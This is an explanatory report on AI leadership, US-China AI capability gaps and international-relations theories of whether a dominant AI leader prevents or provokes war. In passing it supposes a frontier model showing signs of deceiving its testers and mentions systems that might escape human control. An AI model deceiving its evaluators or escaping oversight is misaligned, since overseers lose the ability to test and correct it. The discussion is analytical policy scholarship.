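# Leadership of AI development by one state or company, and the risk of war as power shifts

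## What leading in AI means, and who leads in 2026

An AI leader is the state or company that has the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the means to keep producing them. In 2026 the United States and China are the two states competing for the lead, and a few private companies build the strongest American systems. Officials, company heads and scholars of international relations disagree about whether a clear lead makes war more or less likely. It might discourage war because rivals would see no chance of winning and the leader could set rules that others find worth following. But a state that expects to fall behind permanently might have a reason to fight while it still can.

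### Four kinds of leadership

People disagree about who leads in AI partly because they use "leading" to mean at least four things: having the best models, the most compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), the widest use, or the power to set rules for others. A state or company can have one of these without the rest.

Anthropic, an American AI company, leads in models but not in hardware. In late November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 was the top public model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic rents compute from some of these companies.

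How widely a country's AI is used is a separate measure of leadership. A report by JPMorganChase describes an American strategy focused on the most advanced models and chips, and a Chinese strategy of rapid adoption at home, cheap "good enough" models, and exports of whole technology systems to the developing world. If the Chinese strategy works, much of the world could use Chinese AI while the best models remain American.

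The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Council on Foreign Relations scholar Adam Segal counts three notable models from Europe that year, compared with forty from the United States and fifteen from China. Segal warns that companies could also set rules, by establishing technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content.

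### The basic terms

Dominance is a lead so large that no rival or coalition can resist the leader on matters vital to them. A state can have a very large lead without being dominant, as the United States did from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb but could not make the Soviet Union loosen its hold on eastern Europe. The Soviet Union did dominate eastern Europe, and when Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops stopped it. A hegemon is a dominant state that also makes and upholds rules that others mostly follow, as the United States did for trade and money in the non-communist world after 1945.

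Much of the worry about AI concerns a stronger kind of lead, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on every rival. These arguments usually assume that the advantage would come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, so that one system could do the work of a programmer, a chemist and a lawyer. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all such tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. They report that some analysts fear such a system could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile missile launchers. The rival would then lose its secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.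 The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat the attempt.

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one, as Germany did with Britain before 1914. Scholars call states that accept the existing international rules "satisfied" and those that want to change them "dissatisfied". The United States was largely satisfied when it overtook Britain, while Germany in the 1930s was openly dissatisfied with the Versailles settlement.

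A growing state also faces a commitment problem because it cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Suppose a government expects to have an AI system in three years that can shut down its neighbour's power grid. It can promise today never to do that, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it has the system, and the neighbour already knows this. A security dilemma, by contrast, can arise without any change in who is stronger. It occurs when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, as when a country builds missile defences to protect its cities and thereby weakens its rival's deterrent.

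People often confuse preventive and pre-emptive attacks. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor had started up. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. The difference matters here because an AI lead could give a state a motive for preventive attack even when it doesn't expect to be attacked, if it believes the balance of power will be worse for it later.

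AI standards are agreed technical, safety and security requirements for AI systems, such as testing a model's hacking ability before release. Compute norms are shared or imposed rules on who may buy, own or use large amounts of compute, and under what conditions. American export controls on advanced chips are an example of imposed norms.

### Chips and data centres in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country, and Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". Compute is by far the clearest American advantage over China.

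As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's clusters of graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. These figures are old for this field, and they show where the chips are located rather than who uses them. Chinese companies have long rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US government has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI delayed its releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

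Newer evidence points the same way but doesn't give a national total. A November 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This compares only two sites, and Epoch's database covers only an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion. A country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can make and power enough.

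China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often cite this, along with its engineers and data, as a reason to expect it to win in AI. Zilan Qian examines these claims in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and finds most of them weak. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint. That seems right for the next year or two but is less certain for the 2030s, when China may make far more of its own chips.

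### How far behind China is

The American lead in AI models is usually measured by how many months ago American models first had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. The most direct long-run comparison is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end around the start of 2026.

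In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimates every θ and δ from the table of successes and failures, then compares models by their θ. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

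DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two across other tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, so its estimate calls for some caution, but it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results. The estimate also leaves out price. DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

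A lower figure, four months, is also widely cited. It comes from Epoch AI in May 2026 and compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best open models in Epoch's table are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The conversion into months is also uncertain. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points take about seven months. New models arrive in jumps, so the estimated lag depends heavily on how one matches a trailing model to a date on the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that using the nearest frontier model above or below it gives an error in one direction or the other, and prefers to fit smooth lines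 to both series.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The shorter lags came from 70 separate tasks, and the longer ones came from a smaller number of simulated attacks on whole networks. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability, or about whether open models will repeat the large jump that American models made in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The tests differ, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

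In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Government testers, however, found that Kimi K3 was still well behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment was preliminary, used few tests and did not estimate the lag in months.

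In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). This is the difference in scores on one public benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. It does not measure the lead in time, and the GPQA-Diamond result shows that scores can be close despite a lag of eight months. About seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which put Chinese models somewhat further behind. The lag of up to nine months in the same article is a projection of what may happen if Chinese developers lose access to chips and can no longer train on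 the outputs of American models.

All the measured lags favour the United States, and most fall between four and eight months. Tests that developers cannot see in advance tend to give longer lags. The estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out what laboratories have not released and what an army can do with any of the technology. The spread of the estimates may matter as much to the risk of war as their midpoint, because governments act on the gap they believe exists. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

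### Four views of what a lead does

Some argue that a clear leader keeps the peace, since rivals will not fight a war they are sure to lose and the leader can hold everyone to common standards and compute norms. Opponents answer that trying to become dominant is dangerous because rivals will see it coming and act before it succeeds. Others think an AI lead changes the balance of power less than either side supposes, because nuclear deterrence survives and armies and economies take years to adopt new technology. Still others argue that no one needs to lead, because rivals can jointly make the rules and check that they are followed.

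Each camp reads past power transitions differently. They also disagree about whether two governments could agree on joint rules and keep to them while power is shifting quickly between them, and whether a state that is falling behind would attack a rival's AI programme. Another disagreement is whether other states would accept a leader's rules, particularly if the leader were a company. The pace of AI progress matters to every camp, as does how much of that progress rivals can see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who think AI is overhyped, people who expect a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect highly autonomous systems that may escape human control. A six-month lead would matter little to the first group, but the last group might consider it decisive.

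## The view that one clear leader keeps the peace

The argument that a single strong state keeps the peace is much older than AI. Its modern form comes from economists and political scientists who asked why the world economy collapsed in the 1930s and why the largest wars seem to come when a leading state is losing its lead.

### The leader as supplier of public goods

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long partly because the world economy lacked a leader, since Britain could no longer hold it together and the United States was not yet willing to. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, quote his conclusion that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Political scientists call this view hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international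 regimes*, defines it as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

A public good, such as a lighthouse, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Kindleberger thought that a stable world economy was a public good. A small country knows that its own contribution will hardly affect the outcome, so it is tempted to rely on others to contribute. If every country is small, all are tempted to do this, and together they produce too little of the good even though all would gain from it.

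A large country, by contrast, may gain enough from order to pay for it alone. Suppose, for example, that keeping order costs 30 a year and is worth 100 a year to all states together. If ten equal states each gain 10, none of them will pay 30 alone. But if one state has 40% of the world economy and receives 40% of the benefit, it gains 40, pays 30 and is 10 better off, so it will keep order even if nobody else contributes. The other nine can then free ride without destroying the order. In general, a state that receives a share *s* of the benefit *B* has a reason to pay the whole cost *C* whenever *sB* is greater than *C*.

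According to Webb and Krasner, the leader in practice had to keep its own market open during recessions, supply a currency that others could trade in, lend in a crisis and invest in poorer regions. Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner all thought Britain had played this part in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

Gilpin and Krasner put more weight on security than Kindleberger did. Free trade may make every country richer, but some gain more than others, and a country may refuse a profitable deal if its rival would gain enough to threaten it. A dominant state can worry less about this because it can open its markets without endangering itself. It also has the means, in Krasner's words, to "entice or compel" others to do the same. The same worry applies to AI. An American government might refuse profitable sales of advanced chips to China because the chips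 could strengthen China's army.

### The leader as rule-maker

According to Ikenberry's summary in *Power, order, and change in world politics*, Gilpin's 1981 book *War and Change in World Politics* argues that powerful states come out of major wars able to organise relations between states, and that they do so to protect and advance their own interests. In this account, other states go along partly because the leader can force them to and partly because they share some of its interests or ideas.

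*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) describes a stable international system as one with a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leader. Lesser states can rise and fall within it without causing a major war, as long as these changes do not threaten the vital interests of the strongest states. The hierarchy also determines who has influence where, which leaves fewer disputes open. Gilpin took the link between shifts in power and war from Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

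The peace is at risk when a lesser state grows much faster than the leader. Athens, for example, grew rich and strong through trade and sea power while Sparta, the established leader, fell behind. Greek cities sided with one or the other until any gain for one side was a loss for the other. A series of small diplomatic crises was then enough to start the Peloponnesian War.

Gilpin's theory covers only the rare wars that decide the hierarchy among states, and even there an unstable hierarchy is a necessary but not sufficient cause. He thought most wars come from distrust and escalation, and have little to do with who leads. He also expected power to keep shifting, so that every leader would eventually face a challenger. Anyone who uses his theory to argue for an AI leader therefore needs a reason to think the lead would last, or that the leader could do something useful with it before it faded.

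### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski reached a similar conclusion in *World Politics* (1958). He thought that equality of strength between states was dangerous, whereas supporters of the balance of power thought that it would deter them from attacking each other. He pictured the world as a pyramid with the dominant state at the top, the other great powers below it and weaker states at the bottom. A much weaker state will not attack the dominant state because it would lose, and the dominant state has little reason to attack because it already benefits from the existing rules. War becomes likely when a challenger has nearly caught up and is dissatisfied with those rules.

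A rough formula, which is not Organski's own, shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a challenger has a probability *p* of winning a war, would gain *V* from victory and would lose *c* by fighting. It has a reason to attack only if *pV* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 10%, victory must be worth more than ten times its losses. If the two sides are equal and *p* is 50%, victory need only be worth more than twice its losses. Dissatisfaction raises *V*. A state that already likes the rules gains little by overturning them, so it may stay at peace even after it has caught up.

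Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), in *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war*, quote later power transition theorists who make the same distinction between the conditions for war and the motive. They add that a very dissatisfied state may go to war with a far stronger rival. Japan did this in 1941, when the American economy was several times the size of its own. A large lead should therefore make war less likely, but how the leader treats weaker states also matters.

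### Why a lopsided balance may leave less to fight over

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that a world with one state far ahead of the rest would be both peaceful and lasting. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many scholars had thought such a world would be unstable and prone to conflict. Wohlforth argued that it would avoid contests for the leading position and alliances formed to bring the leader down, two problems that had troubled every earlier system. Other states have little reason to attempt either when the leader is too strong to catch or outweigh. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

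Wohlforth later added a psychological reason. In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, he argues that states, like people, care about rank for its own sake and not only for the safety and wealth it brings. When several states are about equally strong, their ranking is unclear and each can believe it deserves a higher place, so a minor quarrel can become a test of status. If one state is obviously ahead, the others have less to gain by contesting its rank.

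The measured American lead over China in AI is only months and varies with the test. If Wohlforth is right about status, a lead so small and uncertain should do little to discourage rivalry and may even intensify it. To discourage rivalry, the lead would have to be large enough for both governments to recognise it. Wohlforth was also writing about American power as a whole, including the economy and the armed forces. A lead in one technology is a much smaller advantage unless it also strengthens those other areas.

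Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, counted the share of years that great powers spent at war and concluded that a world with one great power was the most prone to conflict. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that this measured little more than the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, because the United States was the only great power in Monteiro's count after 1990. He wrote that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or the chance that any given state was at war.

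But Wohlforth conceded to Monteiro that a lopsided balance of power does not fully explain peace among the major powers, since the leader must also choose to provide security in the most important regions. He also conceded that his own theory had covered only wars between major powers, not wars between a leader and a small state. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a decade after Wohlforth wrote, when the American lead had shrunk, so the invasion does not clearly count for or against his theory.

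### The case for an American or democratic lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known versions of this argument about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to make many years of progress in a very short time. A lead of a year or two could then matter as much as a lead of decades in ordinary military technology. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated a large Iraqi army while losing few of its own soldiers. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence first, because a dictatorship that had it could impose its will on everyone else.

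Aschenbrenner also thought that a comfortable lead would be safer than a close race. If China were only months behind, both sides would be tempted to cut corners. With a longer lead, the United States could slow down at the riskiest point and offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. His theory also offers an answer to Gilpin's problem of the fading lead. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader may pull away before rivals can catch up. That depends on how much AI speeds up the research and on whether rivals can steal or copy the results.

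Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The democracies would secure their supply chains, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported their strategy. The coalition would grow until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing. In 2026 Amodei changed his emphasis and called for the industry to slow down.

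This is close to Krasner's "entice or compel". It also addresses the dissatisfaction that worried Organski, because a state that shares in the benefits has less reason to overturn the rules. But Amodei's bargain requires support for spreading democracy, and the Chinese Communist Party could hardly regard that as a good deal. He also runs a company that stands to gain from restrictions on its foreign competitors.

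The US government has adopted the goal of leading in AI but has made little use of the argument that a clear leader keeps the peace. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, claimed that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a strategy for American dominance in military AI. These documents use "dominance" loosely, to mean being clearly ahead.

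### How a leader could supply safety standards and compute

The public goods argument applies to AI most easily in safety research. The country with the strongest models usually encounters new dangers first, so it can be the first to learn how to test for them. Suppose its laboratories find that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and they develop a test for that ability and a safeguard that blocks it. The work may be expensive, but once it is published, anyone can use it without leaving less for others. The leader has a strong reason to pay for this work even if nobody else does, because an accident anywhere could discredit its AI industry, which is the largest, and an outbreak anywhere could spread to its own people.

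A careless developer abroad could still skip a published safety test. Control of compute might help, because the leader could sell chips, rent out data centres or give access to its best models on condition that the buyer runs the tests and allows inspections. A small country that could never build its own frontier model would then have a reason to keep the rules for as long as it valued access more than the freedom to ignore them.

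The United States is the obvious country to try this because it has a large share of the world's compute. But a rival that can make its own chips can refuse, so the arrangement works best when the leader has no close competitor.

Compute is not a public good, because two laboratories cannot use the same chip at once and the seller can cut off a buyer. A leader could make access more like a public good by guaranteeing supply to everyone who keeps the rules, much as a central bank lends to sound banks in a crisis. Other states would have to trust the leader to keep that guarantee during a political dispute.

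### A leader that serves itself

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent leader provides order and lets others benefit, while a coercive leader can force others to contribute. Snidal argues that both versions work only if order is a public good and the other states cannot organise themselves to provide it.

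AI fits the first assumption badly. A leader that can withhold compute can demand things unrelated to safety in return for access, such as minerals, votes at the United Nations or low taxes on its companies. Segal fears that AI companies will make similar demands. The leader could also abuse safety standards by writing tests that its own companies pass easily and foreign ones do not.

The second assumption is that the world needs a single leader. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the leader's share of the benefit has fallen from 40 to 28 and a second state's share has risen to 28. Neither will now pay 30 alone, so the original theory predicts that order will collapse. But if they pay 15 each, both come out 13 ahead, and each knows that the arrangement will end if it stops paying. The old leader came out only 10 ahead when it paid for everything. Snidal's formal models show that a leader's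 decline can also lead to a better outcome for states as a group, with a fairer distribution of the gains.

The world economy after 1970 gives him some support. Webb and Krasner report that the American share of output among the rich countries of the OECD fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all predicted that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable, but trade kept growing faster than output. This isn't a clean test, because the American share stayed near 40% after 1970 and the United States remained by far the largest economy.

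A supporter of American leadership can answer that abuse would push other countries to build their own chips and models, so a sensible leader would hold back. This answer is good over ten or twenty years but weak over two or three, when most countries would have no other supplier. Snidal's objection also doesn't refute the whole case for peace, since a selfish leader may still be too strong to attack. But a selfish leader gives other states more reason to be dissatisfied, and in Organski's theory a dissatisfied state becomes dangerous once it is strong enough to challenge the leader.

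### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Supporters also expect a lead to give developers time to deal with safety problems. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in 2026, and a new model shows signs of deceiving its testers. Its developers could pause work for six months to find the cause and still be two months ahead when they resumed, provided the rival did not speed up. A country level with its rival would fall six months behind if it paused for that long.

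Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this reasoning into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The hostility between the teams, *e*, is also between 0 and 1. When *e* is 1, each team thinks a victory by another team would be as bad as a disaster.

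When two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the hostility between them. If the leader were any more cautious, the team behind would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 60%, but so does keeping the lead at 0.2 and halving the hostility. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

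The leading team in the model gives up as much speed for safety as its lead allows, because it knows the risk and wants to avoid it. A real government or company might instead use its lead to get further ahead, and then the lead would not improve safety. Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend. The AI Action Plan called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, but it did not commit the country to slowing down to wait for the results. Qian found no agreed figure in Washington for how large a lead is enough, and without one, officials can always decide that the present lead is too small to give up any of it for safety.

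Supporters can fairly reply that a country without a lead has even less room to slow down on its own. But it is hard for any one company to use its country's lead. If Anthropic stopped work for six months, its American competitors would probably overtake it before a Chinese company did. The United States could use its eight-month lead to slow down only if its leading laboratories agreed to stop together or the government made them.

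## The view that seeking dominance provokes war

Critics of the case for a clear AI leader argue that even if a dominant leader would keep the peace, the attempt to become one could start a war. They focus on the years before a lead exists, when other states can see one country heading for dominance and still have the means to stop it. The case for a clear leader is mostly about what happens afterward.

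### Why states resist a would-be dominant power

Balance-of-power theory holds that states try to stop any one of them from becoming strong enough to control the rest, usually by arming or forming alliances. They judge a rival mainly by what it could do, because they cannot be sure what it wants now or will want later. *The Past and Future of War* lists Philip II's Spain, the France of Louis XIV and Napoleon, and imperial and Nazi Germany among the powers whose leaders started wars in the hope of hegemony. Coalitions fought all of these powers, and none achieved hegemony. The theory predicted events less well after 1990. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern supporter, expected other great powers to emerge soon and challenge the United States, but twenty years later Monteiro still counted only one great power.

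Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain why good intentions may not help. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit. States also face a version of the commitment problem, because even a leader who means to keep a promise cannot bind a successor.

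Before 1914, Britain wanted a navy that could protect its imports. Any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet, the British saw it only as a threat.

A state protected by the sea or strong fortifications can be safe without alarming others. But Jervis points out that a state made safe by superior power alarms others, because it can exploit them at little risk to itself. A large American lead in AI would give the United States this second kind of safety.

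He thought the danger depended on whether attack was easier than defence, and on whether states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1914, most European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the belief had already helped to start the war. Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI, since the same data centre can train a model to repair security flaws or to exploit them. Nobody yet knows whether AI will give attackers an advantage. The experience of 1914 suggests that a widespread belief in such an advantage would be dangerous even if it were false.

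### Why a declining state might attack

Balance-of-power theory does not predict which state will attack. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that major wars usually begin when a militarily strong state attacks because it expects a deep decline that it cannot otherwise prevent. It would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Germany in 1914 is one of his main examples. It had a formidable army, but its leaders feared that Russia, with far more people and land, would overtake it within a few years.

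In Organski's theory, the danger comes from a rising challenger that dislikes the existing rules. Copeland's attacker is a declining state that may be content with them. Applied to AI, the main risk under Organski's theory would be a dissatisfied China as it caught up, while under Copeland's it would be any great power that expected to fall behind for good. China's economy has been rising for decades, but if American AI were about to pull away, China would become a strong state facing sudden decline. The United States would be in the same position if a Chinese laboratory made the breakthrough.

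Copeland thought that a declining state with several strong rivals would attack only if it had a large military advantage, because it might have to fight them all. With one main rival, it might attack even if the two were roughly equal. This makes his theory more worrying for the United States and China than for a world of five or six equal powers. But his cases from the nuclear age are crises that stopped short of war, so they are better evidence that nuclear powers will take great risks to avoid decline than that one will attack another.

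### Monteiro's count of war years

Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* deals with the period after one state has pulled ahead. He counts in "great power years", so two great powers over ten years make twenty. From 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, they were at war for 143 of 791 such years, or 18%. From 1946 to 1989, when there were two, the share was 16%. From 1990 to 2011, the United States was the only great power, and it was at war in 13 of 22 years, or 59%, fighting over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq.

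The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of those 13 years, which supports Wohlforth's objection to the count. The starting date also matters. *The Past and Future of War* reports that the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. These percentages use a different measure from Monteiro's, but they suggest that he began his count in an unusually peaceful century.

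His explanation is more useful for AI than his count. A small state threatened by one of two great powers can look to the other for protection, but if there is only one great power, a small state that refuses to go along with it has no protector. The small state may build nuclear weapons or try to change the situation in its favour, and the leader may attack to stop it. This can happen even if the leader only wants to preserve the existing order, because small states cannot be certain it will stick to that aim. If the leader withdraws from world affairs instead, other major powers may fight each other. An AI leader that enforced compute norms could get into many quarrels with states that resist it, for example with a government that refused to let inspectors into a data centre.

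Monteiro accepts that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one. He also says his theory no longer applies if the leader becomes strong enough to control every other state's conduct abroad. His evidence therefore concerns small wars under an incomplete lead, and does not show that seeking dominance would cause war between the United States and China.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race defeats its own purpose. They don't try to show that the beliefs behind it are false. They accept those beliefs and work out what else follows from them:

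1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If it would not, there would be little need to come first.
2. Other states understand this and care above all about their own survival. If they did not, the United States would have no rival to race against.
3. A military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival.
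4. A state that faces such a threat has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

The advantage would also have to arrive quickly. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or foresee the result and interfere in time.

A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against American data centres and chip factories. An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the rival as losing the race, so an attack makes sense only if the rival's leaders think they can keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players were not risking their own cities.

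In their view, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win.

### Do rivals share the belief?

Katzke and Futerman reply that if China does not understand the stakes, the United States has no reason to race. But a government might still want to reach superintelligence before its rivals realised what it would mean, and they would have no reason to attack while they remained unaware.

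The situation in 2026 may be close to this. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models.

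But a strategy that relies on China not knowing the stakes is a poor one, because Americans keep announcing them where Chinese officials can read them. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and Amodei's 2024 essay called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

### Can a state hide the project?

A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity, and many chips and researchers, all of which foreign governments can watch. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which was far more secretive than any AI company.

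Katzke and Futerman think that the leader will lose its lead if spies can steal its work, but that a rival unable to steal it has only force left. For now, theft looks much easier than force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would keep out the most capable states. A rival that can steal a model has little reason to bomb the building where it was trained. Better security could therefore prolong the lead but also make an attack more likely.

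Hiding how close the project is to success may be easier than hiding the project itself. AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and even its developers often misjudge what it can do. A rival might therefore attack a project that was years from success, or wait until it was too late to stop it.

### Do rivals expect to win?

A rival that expects to win the AI race has no reason to start a war. But it will expect to win only if the race is close, and then neither side can slow down for safety without risking a loss. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a comfortable lead. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead long enough to be useful for safety is also long enough to frighten the other side into attacking.

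A rival could also expect to lose the race and still feel safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, China could accept having models four to eight months behind the leading ones, unless AI began to improve itself so fast that a few months' lead amounted to many levels. This argument gives little support to racing, because it implies that coming first by a small margin does not matter much.

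This argument applies only to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could still try to keep a general technological advantage over China. Export controls, for example, need not provoke an attack. But foreign governments may find it hard to tell whether a new data centre is meant for building superintelligence or for keeping a general advantage.

### Doubts about preventive war

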